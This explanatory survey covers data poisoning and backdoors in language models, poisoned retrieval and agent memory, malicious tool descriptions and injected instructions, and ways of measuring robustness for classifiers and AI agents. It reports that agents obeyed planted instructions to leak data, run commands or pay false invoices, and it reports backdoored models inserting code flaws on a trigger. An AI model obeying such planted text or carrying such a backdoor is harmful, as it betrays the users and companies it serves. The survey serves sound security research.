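Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one brand over another. When this text made up 0.1 percent of the tokens, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After clean post-training, the difference fell to 2.6 points, though smaller models kept more of the bias.

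A more dangerous backdoor survived much better. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands. The planted command downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website, where the attacker can rewrite it at any time. The trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, so an employee could set off the backdoor by asking for help with a file.

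With 0.1 percent of the text poisoned, the attack worked on 92.7 percent of prompts in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion. These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command. If each try had an 8 percent chance, at least one of 32 would succeed about 93 percent of the time, so the agent may not run the command on most single attempts. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command. They also matched clean models on capability tests, scoring 58.5 percent against 58.3 percent at the largest size.

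After post-training, the attack succeeded only 3.2 percent of the time when the poison was sample conversations that showed the behaviour, but 92.7 percent of the time when it was ordinary-looking documents that stated the rule as a fact. Such documents are also harder to filter out, because a plausible technical note lacks the recognisable format of a conversation and contains little else that a filter could detect.

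The attack also needed far more than 250 documents. At 0.1 percent, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000. With a different trigger, a rare string of characters, 2,500 documents gave 1.4 percent success in a single run, compared with 20 percent at the full amount. So even if a near-constant number of documents can make a model produce gibberish, that doesn't mean the same number can plant a malicious command.

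It is still unclear whether larger models are more at risk. The brand preference faded more in larger models, but the malicious command persisted better in them. Both teams used models far smaller than commercial ones. Post-training doesn't reliably disable backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning*, clean training on preferred answers deactivated a backdoor, but the same kind of training hardly affected the one planted by Hu and colleagues.

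### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction to the training data, the resulting model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

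Clarke and colleagues suggest a statistical explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so training can't separate their effects and mostly links German to the task. The clean lists include the task without German, which makes the name the better predictor of German.

The team found the same effect with a harmful trait, using examples of a model cheating on tasks, each with a system prompt that asked it to cheat. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7 to 15.7 percent but did not change the rate under a normal prompt. A company that tests each dataset separately could therefore approve both and still create a backdoor by combining them. The share of poisoned data also doesn't reliably predict the danger. With 30,000 number lists in total, the German backdoor was strongest when 30 percent were poisoned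 and absent when all of them were.

### Tampered models

Many companies build on models trained by others. An attacker who publishes such a model doesn't need to get poisoned data past another developer's filters. Suppose the accounts assistant runs on a downloaded model with a backdoor that makes it approve any invoice with a certain reference number. The company could fine-tune the model on its own invoices and see excellent results while the backdoor remained in place.

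Vassilev and colleagues report that such backdoors can survive fine-tuning and additional safety training. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Standard software checks don't help much against this kind of backdoor. A digital fingerprint can confirm that a file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest. Security scanners look for dangerous code, but the backdoor is spread across the model's numerical weights. Researchers have developed methods to reconstruct triggers or find unusual activity inside a model, but most were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers. A trigger that depends on a text's meaning is harder to find.

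### Poisoned knowledge bases

Many workflows retrieve documents and give them to the model along with the question, so an attacker can change an answer without altering the model. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then plants text among the documents. The workflow must retrieve that text when someone asks the question, and the text must lead the model to give the false answer.

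The planted passage has to meet two conditions. For retrieval, its embedding has to be among the closest to the question's. For generation, the model has to give the false answer after reading the passage. These conditions can conflict, since a copy of the question would score very well on retrieval but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build the passage from two parts, one that resembles the question and one that makes the false claim.

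In one attack, researchers added five false passages per question to a database of 2.7 million texts, without access to the retrieval system or the language model. The attack produced the intended false answer for 97 percent of the chosen questions. The passages were false statements rather than instructions, so a filter that looks for planted commands could easily miss them. In the accounts assistant's records, such a passage might be a note falsely stating that a supplier has changed banks.

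Later work suggests that this figure is too high for many real systems. *Confundo* (2026) points out that earlier experiments often used very short documents, while real systems split long ones into chunks. Splitting can separate the part that resembles the question from the part with the false claim. Many systems also use a reranker, a second model that examines the retrieved passages more closely and reorders them. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) found that reranking greatly reduced the success of existing attacks.

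But an attacker can plan for these steps. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) describes an attack designed for chunking and reranking, which consistently beat the older methods. Testers can see where an attack fails by measuring the two conditions separately. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) reports both the share of planted passages that the system retrieves and the share of final answers that contain the false claim and omit the true one.

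### Poisoned memory

Some agents save notes from one session to use in another, and an attacker can poison these notes without direct access to the agent's memory. The agent first reads hostile content, such as a web page or email, and saves part of it. Later, perhaps in a conversation with a different purpose, it retrieves the note and acts on it.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that earlier security benchmarks missed this because they delivered the attack and measured its effect in the same session. Suppose a supplier's email leads the accounts assistant to save a note that the supplier's invoices need no matching order. If the email contains no invoice, nothing goes wrong that day. A month later, the assistant pays a false bill, and that bill is the only outside text in the session.

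Deleting the original email doesn't remove the note, and the agent may already have copied the note's content into others. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested several memory systems and found that one poisoned observation could affect later sessions. *MemPoison* (2026) found that defences applied when an agent saves a note were much less effective against indirect attacks.

### Malicious tools and tool descriptions

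The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect models to tools. Each tool comes with a description in ordinary language, which the agent's software gives to the model so that it can choose and use the tool. Whoever publishes a tool can therefore feed text to the model before the agent has read any email or web page. A currency converter might convert currencies correctly while its description contains an instruction to send recent invoices along with each request. An attacker who takes over a trusted tool can add such an instruction after a company has approved the tool.

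*When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark of how often this works, with 32 test cases covering harms such as running commands, leaking private data and deleting files. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with five runs per case. In each run, a user made a harmless request, such as asking for a summary of a document, and a poisoned description told the model to do something else as well.

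The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the team reset before every case. Scripts checked for side effects, such as a new file or a record of data sent to a server, and a person reviewed the evidence. An attack did not count as successful if the agent only talked about doing something harmful.

The attacks' average success rate ranged from 72.3 percent for Qwen3 32B to 99.7 percent for GPT-4o. The agents also completed between 92 and almost 100 percent of the users' requests, so a user would often have seen no sign of trouble. Attacks through altered versions of familiar tools succeeded 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 82.8 percent for new tools. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to greater trust in familiar tools. But the two types of attack also disguised their instructions differently, one as routine maintenance and the other as a requirement of the tool,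 which could explain some of the difference.

Small differences in these results deserve little weight. Five of the six harm categories include a score of 98 percent, which takes at least 40 runs in each, but each model had only 160 runs across all six. The same caution applies to the test of a filter meant to block malicious prompts. The filter reduced attack success against GPT-4o from 99.7 to 84.4 percent, but success against Gemini rose from 98.0 to 99.8 percent. Liu and colleagues take the increase as evidence that such filters can backfire, but it amounts to about three runs. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

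Claude models occasionally refused to use a tool because its description contained an instruction unrelated to the task, such as collecting a secret key. DeepSeek and Claude models sometimes followed the malicious instruction, detected that the result conflicted with the user's request, and tried to undo it. An agent can restore a deleted file if a copy exists, but it can't take back a key that has already reached the attacker.

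## How is robustness measured for classifiers?

Many workflows contain classifiers, such as the accounts assistant's email filter or a bank's fraud detector. Researchers developed the formal measures of robustness using image classifiers. An image is already a list of numbers, so a small change is easy to define, and people can check whether the picture still shows the same thing.

### The permitted changes

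A robustness score depends on what the attacker may change. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the permitted set around an image x as every valid image z within a fixed distance of it:

S(x) = { z : distance(x, z) ≤ ε, with every number in z between 0 and 1 }.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. If the classifier labels x correctly but mislabels some z in the set, that z is an adversarial example.

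The most common distance is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number. Image files usually store brightness in levels from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number in the image by up to eight levels. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), where δᵢ is the change to number i. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, has 3,072 numbers, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one number by about 127 levels or all of them by about 2.3.

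### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy applies the worst-case idea of Carlini and colleagues to right and wrong answers. For N test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ and a classifier f,

robust accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ min over z in S(xᵢ) of 1[f(z) = yᵢ],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An image therefore counts only if the classifier gets every permitted version of it right. The unchanged image is one of those versions, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the ordinary score without an attack.

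With a perturbation limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of the image, too many to check. Testers instead search for a version that the classifier gets wrong. They may miss one, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure for those test images. A lower limit requires a proof, such as a certified radius within which no change to the image can alter the classifier's answer.

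### Projected gradient descent

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs white-box access and a loss function L, which is higher the worse the classifier does on the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it as follows:

1. Start from the image plus a random permitted change.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a slight change in each number.
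3. Move every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Put any number that has left the permitted range back at the nearest edge of it. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

For the ℓ∞ norm, steps 2 to 4 amount to

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) ),

where Π is the projection. Suppose one number starts at level 100, the budget is eight levels and each step is two. If the gradient keeps pointing up, the number goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient changes direction because other parts of the image have changed, the number can come back down.

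More steps usually make the attack stronger. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers had 87.3 percent accuracy on unmodified images, 56.1 percent against a one-step attack, 50.0 percent against seven steps of PGD and 45.8 percent against 20. The team also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on a few images and found that the final losses were all similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

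Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the usual loss, cross-entropy. This loss is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. When p is extremely close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of its decisions.

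### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack, with settings that stay the same for every classifier:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows, each time resuming from the best point so far.
- APGD-DLR replaces the loss with (best wrong score − correct score) / (highest score − third-highest score). Multiplying every score by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. The version in AutoAttack adapts the formula to aim at nine wrong labels in turn.
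- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, then checks whether it fits the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes up to 5,000 random changes to an image and keeps those that help.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The results for one CIFAR-10 classifier published in 2019, scaled down from 10,000 test images to 1,000, show the effect of this rule at a budget of 8/255:

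| Test | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| No attack | 928 |
| APGD-CE | 696 |
| APGD-DLR | 297 |
| FAB | 291 |
| Square Attack | 668 |
| All four, worst result for each image | 269 |

FAB was the strongest single attack, but 22 of the 291 images that the classifier still labeled correctly under FAB were misclassified under another attack. Robust accuracy is therefore 26.9 percent, compared with a clean accuracy of 92.8 percent. Averaging the results of the four attacks would give 48.8 percent, but that figure isn't useful because an attacker needs only one attack to work. The classifier's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 66.9 percent.

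Different attacks fail on different classifiers. On one defence, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.3 to 20.4 percent. Across 49 classifiers without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower score than the original paper reported for all but one, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. Croce and Hein still recommend it only as a minimum test for new defences.

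The number of images affects how precise the score is. If a test uses 1,000 randomly chosen images, a score of 26.9 percent has a margin of sampling error of nearly three points either way. That margin does not account for how much a better attack would lower the score.

### Where RobustBench stands

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. Its organisers created it because thousands of papers had appeared on adversarial robustness and it was unclear which defences worked. They run AutoAttack on every entry, restrict the kinds of model they accept, and welcome attacks designed for a particular defence, since these may lower that defence's score further.

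Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the leaderboard in July 2026, when its newest model dated from 2024. These were the leading results:

| Test images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (larger photos, 1,000 categories) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

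The ImageNet budget is half as large as the CIFAR-10 one, so the two scores don't measure resistance to the same attacker.

All four leaders use a technique from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) that modifies an already robust classifier. It replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. Small variations around the average contribute little to ordinary accuracy, but an attacker can exploit them. The technique raised the best CIFAR-10 score from 73.7 to 75.3 percent and the best ImageNet score from 59.6 to 62.1 percent.

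These gains may be overstated because MeanSparse also hides gradients, which can make an attack fail without making the classifier more robust. Amini and colleagues tested an attack designed to account for MeanSparse, and most of the improvement remained, but only on a much smaller classifier. The scores without MeanSparse, 73.7 and 59.6 percent, are safer estimates of what the field has achieved. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) reports another addition that improves leading models and warns that standard attacks alone would overstate its benefit.

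Classifiers have slowly become more robust on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack with the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' early classifier had a robust accuracy of 44.0 percent, and the best one that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 had 59.5 percent.

### Adversarial training

The leading entries all depend on adversarial training, which means attacking the classifier throughout its training. For each batch of images, the developer runs an attack such as PGD to find harmful versions, then adjusts the model's parameters θ to get those versions right. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the aim is

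min over θ of the average of [ max over z in S(x) of L(θ, z, y) ].

The attacker looks for the perturbation that maximizes the classifier's loss (the inner maximum), and the developer trains the classifier to make that maximum as small as possible (the outer minimum). The attack used in training has to be strong enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained against a one-step attack with a large perturbation budget, the classifier learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to PGD, a multi-step attack.

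Amini and colleagues trained the same small design, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The accuracy under Croce and Hein's automatic version of PGD shows what the method gains and costs:

| ℓ∞ budget in the test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| 1/255 | 49.1% | 81.1% |
| 2/255 | 4.9% | 77.7% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.9% |
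| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.1% |

A change of one brightness level halved the ordinary classifier's accuracy. But the robust classifier was almost ten percentage points less accurate on clean images, and its protection weakened quickly against changes larger than those it was trained on. At 16/255, its accuracy was 12.0 percent.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a typical ten-step attack makes each training step use nine times as much compute. Robust classifiers also need to be larger. Some of Mądry and colleagues' smaller networks gave every image the same label when trained against PGD, though they could learn the task with ordinary training. Robust classifiers can need a lot of training data too. Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model, which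 scored 73.7 percent, trained on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic images.

Researchers fitted curves to hundreds of training runs to predict how robustness would improve with more computing power. The curves levelled off near 90 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. The largest runs used little more than 10²¹ operations, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it suggests that scaling up existing methods won't be enough to solve the problem.

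### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary ones. The leading robust classifier was 5.9 points behind the best ordinary one on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 points behind on ImageNet. Part of that gap comes from differences in design and training data. Between robust and ordinary models of the same or similar design, the average gap ranged from 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget to 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For exact matches alone, it ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

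Two robust models each scored about 0.4 points higher than their ordinary counterparts. This is weak evidence that robustness doesn't have to reduce performance. The ordinary ImageNet models were trained with an older method, and one trained with a newer method might have beaten the robust model.

For some kinds of data, making a classifier robust unavoidably lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a simple mathematical model in 2019. As an illustration, suppose an email fraud filter uses one strong clue that the sender can't alter and that is right 95 percent of the time. It also uses 100 weak clues, each equal to +0.3 for fraud or −0.3 for a genuine email, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

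The average of the weak clues has a standard deviation of 0.1, so 0.3 is three standard deviations from zero. A filter that goes by the sign of that average would be right 99.9 percent of the time. But an attacker who can shift each weak clue by 0.6 can move the average from +0.3 to −0.3, and the same rule is then wrong 99.9 percent of the time. A robust filter has to rely on the strong clue, which is right 95 percent of the time.

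This doesn't prove that photographs work the same way. If images from different categories always differed by more than twice the budget, a classifier could in principle be perfectly accurate and robust by giving each altered image the label of the nearest original. Training might still fail to produce such a classifier. Wang suggests this could happen because a classifier's usual final layer responds strongly to small differences, which helps it separate similar categories but also magnifies an attacker's changes.

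The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard rose from 62.6 percent for models published in 2019 to 77.4 percent for those from 2024. Bunzel found that, among CIFAR-10 models built for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a system combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one came closest to the best ordinary model, with a gap of 4.3 points. So some of the loss came from poor methods, but nobody has yet shown how to remove all of it.

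### Are tiny pixel changes a realistic test?

A common objection is that real attackers have no reason to keep every pixel within eight levels of the original. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a content filter can crop it, rotate it or cover part of it. Mądry and colleagues accept that better measures of visual similarity are needed, but defend robustness against a well-defined class of attacks as "an important stepping stone towards fully resistant deep learning models".

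The formula for robust accuracy supports part of this defence. If an attacker can make all the tiny changes and others as well, the worst case is at least as bad as with the tiny changes alone. A classifier with 10 percent robust accuracy against tiny changes therefore can't score higher against the larger set. The tiny changes are also clearly defined, so other researchers can repeat a test and compare results.

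But this holds only if the attacker can make such tiny changes. Someone who uploads an image file controls every pixel, whereas a supplier who posts a paper invoice for a clerk to scan doesn't, because the printer and scanner also alter the image. A poor score at 8/255 may therefore be weak evidence of the risk that supplier poses.

A good score against one kind of attack doesn't show that a classifier can withstand other changes, though some protection does carry over. Amini and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, still scored 60.0 percent against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of about 0.5. Large rotations and stickers differ much more from the attacks it trained on. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also cautions against assuming that robust classifiers sort images as people do.

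A change within the perturbation budget sometimes alters what the picture shows, so the original label may no longer fit. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best model. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some of these looked like a different animal. Leaving out the 727 images raised the model's robust accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 percent. The exact correction is uncertain because the only human raters were three members of the research team, but the results suggest that 100 percent is the wrong target at this budget.

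Newer systems are also vulnerable to tiny changes in their inputs. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested LLaVA-v1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. Without adversarial training, the model's average score on four captioning and question-answering tests was only 1.0 under attack at 4/255. Versions with more adversarial training did much better. A workflow that uses such a model to read uploaded invoices could have the same weakness.

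### Text, malware and fraud data

For other kinds of data, the formula for robust accuracy still works, but the permitted set has to change. A more general version is

S(x) = { z : the attacker can produce z, z still serves the attacker's purpose, and the cost of changing x into z is at most B },

where B is a budget in whatever unit suits the attack.

For text, B might be the number of changed words. If an attacker may replace five words in a 200-word email, with ten possible substitutes for each, there are about 250 trillion possible versions. PGD's small steps don't work on words, so a tester can instead find the words that most affect the classifier's score and try substitutes for those first. It is harder to decide which versions keep the meaning the attacker needs. A word budget allows adding "not", which can reverse a sentence, but may exclude a complete paraphrase that preserves the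 message.

An attacker who alters malware to evade a classifier has to keep it working, so they can't change arbitrary bytes, but they can often add code that never runs. The size of the addition matters less than with images, because the altered file doesn't have to pass for the original. A tester should run each altered program to confirm that it is still harmful.

An attacker can change some entries in fraud data more easily than others. Changing a payment's description is free, splitting the payment into smaller ones may incur fees, and making an account look two years old may take two years. Entries must also be consistent with each other, so the parts of an invoice must add up to its total. A limit on the attacker's money and time describes this attacker better than a single distance across all the entries.

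Accuracy can mislead when fraud is rare. If 100 of 10,000 invoices are fraudulent, a filter that accepts everything is 99 percent accurate. It also has 99 percent robust accuracy if only the fraudsters alter their invoices. A more useful measure is the share of fraudulent invoices that a filter still catches after the worst permitted change to each. If a filter catches 90 of the 100 without an attack and 55 with one, its detection rate falls from 90 percent to 55 percent. The company also needs to know how many genuine invoices the filter blocks, since a filter that rejects everything would catch all 100 frauds under any attack.

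## How is robustness measured for language models and agents?

A language model can answer a request in countless ways, and people may disagree about which are acceptable. This makes its robustness harder to measure than that of a fraud filter, where someone can usually establish which of two answers about an invoice is right. Agents add another complication because the harm may lie in what they do rather than in what they write.

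### Why robust accuracy doesn't carry over

Measuring robust accuracy requires a set of permitted changes to each input and a correct answer for each input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that researchers studying language models usually have neither. These researchers almost always let the attacker write anything, which makes some successes trivial. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence and it does, the output is harmful, but researchers learn nothing about the model. The field has no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

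Success is also harder to define. A tester can tell whether an image classifier made a mistake by comparing two labels. Judging whether a reply is harmful requires interpreting a policy, and may also require knowing whether dangerous instructions would actually work. Rando and colleagues point out that non-experts find this difficult too.

The search for the worst case is also weaker, because the small steps of projected gradient descent don't work on text. Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that people were still better than automated methods at finding worst-case inputs for language models. A measured failure rate therefore depends heavily on who or what ran the search. Developers also update commercial models without announcing it, so a tester who repeats an experiment a month later may be testing a different system.

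Rando and colleagues also describe a more hopeful view, which some researchers hold. An image classifier has to label every picture correctly, while a model that resists jailbreaks only has to avoid certain behaviour. This helps most when the behaviour is easy to specify. For example, testers can use payment records to check the rule "never pay an account that isn't on file", which is easier than testing "never help anyone do harm".

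### The basic rates

Most tests of language models and agents report an attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = trials in which the attacker achieves the stated goal / all attack trials.

This rate means little without a measure of usefulness, since a model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero. Three other rates show what a defence costs:

- Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes when nobody is attacking it.
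- Utility under attack is the share that it completes during an attack.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a defence wrongly blocks.

Suppose a tester gives the accounts assistant 100 genuine invoices, each with a planted instruction to pay someone else as well:

| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant pays the genuine invoice | 60 | 15 |
| Assistant doesn't pay it | 17 | 8 |

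The ASR is 23 percent. Utility under attack is 75 percent if it includes the 15 cases in which the assistant paid both the supplier and the thief, and 60 percent if it doesn't. Published definitions differ on whether to include such cases. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts a user's task as solved only if there were no harmful side effects. *SecOPD* (2026), which uses a later version of the same benchmark, describes the measure as success at the user's task and notes that it can overlap with the attacker's success. A reader who sees only an ASR of 23 percent and a utility of 75 percent can tell only that the user's task succeeded and the attack failed in somewhere between 52 and 75 percent of cases.

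### AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a widely used test of indirect prompt injection. It simulates four settings: an office with email, calendar and files, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency, and a bank. In each, an agent has working tools and made-up data. A test case combines a user task, such as paying a bill saved in a file, with an injection task, such as sending money to the attacker's account. It runs as follows:

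1. The software plants the attacker's instruction where outsiders' text could plausibly appear, such as in an email or a file that the task requires the agent to read.
2. The agent receives the user's request and chooses which tools to use.
3. After the run, one piece of code compares the simulated accounts, inboxes and files with their original state to see whether the agent completed the user's task.
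4. Another piece of code checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

Every user task in a setting is paired with every injection task in that setting. The banking setting has 16 user tasks and nine injection tasks, which makes 144 cases. The benchmark's first version had 97 user tasks and 629 cases, while the version used in *SecOPD* has 949 cases. The added cases are all in the office setting, which grew from 240 cases to 560.

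A change in the mix of cases can change an agent's score even if the agent stays the same. If attacks succeed in 10 percent of office cases and 50 percent of the others, the overall ASR is 35 percent on the first version and 26 percent on the later one. Such a gap between settings is realistic. In 2024, attacks on an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 92 percent of the time in the Slack setting, where attackers controlled much of the text tools returned, but attacks on the best agents succeeded less than 25 percent of the time overall.

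An agent can also seem robust because it is incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of the time tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones accepted the attacker's instruction and then failed to carry it out. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports that the small open model Gemma3-4B resisted attacks better than Qwen3-4B but completed fewer ordinary tasks. AgentDojo partly addresses this problem by also giving the agent each injection task as an ordinary request from the user. If the agent can't do the task even then, its failure to do it under attack is weak evidence of resistance.

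Some test cases distort the scores in other ways. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one in which the planted text replaces the bill that the user wants paid. No agent could complete that task, so measured utility under attack is too low. One injection task in the travel setting counts as successful only if the agent both books the most expensive hotel in Paris and emails the user's personal information to the attacker. The GPT-4o agent often did one of the two, but the task's ASR was 0 percent.

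The benchmark also shows why a defence needs more than a low ASR. One defence in the 2024 tests was a classifier that scanned all tool output and stopped the agent if it detected an injection. It cut attack success sharply but raised many false alarms. In a later run reported in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, the GPT-4o agent completed 60.9 percent of users' tasks under attack without a defence and 32.0 percent with such a detector. Even correct detections lowered utility, because stopping the agent also ended the user's task.

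### Programmatic checks and language-model judges

AgentDojo's checks are ordinary code, so they give the same result every time, and persuasive wording cannot change it. But someone has to write a check for every task, and each check detects only what its author thought of. Some harms also leave no trace in the system's records. In an example from *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026), an agent correctly refuses an unauthorised refund, so the refund log shows no problem, but its reply reveals a customer's personal details. The benchmark therefore uses code to check the agent's actions and a language model to check what it wrote.

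Researchers who study jailbreaks rely on such language-model judges far more, since the harm is usually in the text. Rando and colleagues identify three problems with them:

- Judges are less accurate than people, and many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless.
- An attack that fools the tested model may also fool the judge.
- A defence may use a filter that resembles the judge. In the extreme case it uses the same model, blocks everything the judge would call unsafe, and gets a perfect score.

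Debenedetti and colleagues avoided model judges mainly because an instruction that hijacks an agent could also hijack the model grading it. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, manipulated the verdicts of one small judge model in up to 73.8 percent of attempts.

Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge whether attacks had succeeded and compared its verdicts with AgentDojo's own checks. The judge caught every successful attack, but it also counted many failures as successes. Of the attacks on Qwen3-4B that it called successful, only 52.3 percent had worked. For GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when the tests began, the figure was 29.4 percent. Since the judge's overall accuracy on GPT-5 was 85.9 percent, this implies that about 6 percent of the attacks worked, while the judge reported about 20 percent. The comparison is a little harsh because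 the judge saw only the agent's first response and graded its apparent intention, and some agents presumably tried to obey the attacker but failed.

Judges did even worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). The researchers attacked four open models, kept the responses that one judge had flagged as harmful, and had people grade them. People found 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement among several judges didn't reliably mean they were right, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

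These figures describe judges' accuracy only on responses that the first judge flagged as unsafe. The audit left out the rest, most of which were probably plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. Errors on the flagged responses matter most because those responses determine the ASR.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of such errors. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. On average, the judge reports

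ASR = tα + f(1 − α).

Suppose attacks on two models both succeed 50 percent of the time, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each model's responses correctly. Let t be the share of successful attacks that the judge marks as successes, and f the share of failed attacks that it marks as successes. If t is 0.9 and f is 0.3 for the first model, its reported attack success rate (ASR) is 60 percent. If t is 0.76 and f is 0.16 for the second, its reported ASR is 46 percent. The second model appears much safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Testers can estimate t and f by having people label a sample of each model's responses, then calculate the true success rate, α = (ASR − f)/(t − f). The judge's errors matter even more when attacks rarely succeed. If the true rate is 1 percent, t is 0.9 and f is 0.05, the reported ASR is nearly 6 percent, and most of the attacks counted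 as successes actually failed.

The test requests can also be faulty. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that some asked for harmless information, such as tips on using adult dating apps. Ten of the requests were meant to make a model break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but they judged that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case. A high attack success rate on such requests may just mean that a model is willing to answer reasonable questions.

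### How many tries the attacker gets

A real attacker can often try again. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each try has an independent 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 tries succeeds 63 percent of the time. But an attack success rate (ASR) of 1 percent can also come from a system that always fails in one scenario out of 100 and never fails in the other 99. In that case, the ASR is still 1 percent after 100 tries per scenario.

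A measure that covers both cases is success within N tries, often written ASR@N. If pᵢ is the chance of success per try in scenario i, and there are K scenarios,

ASR@N = (1/K) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ].

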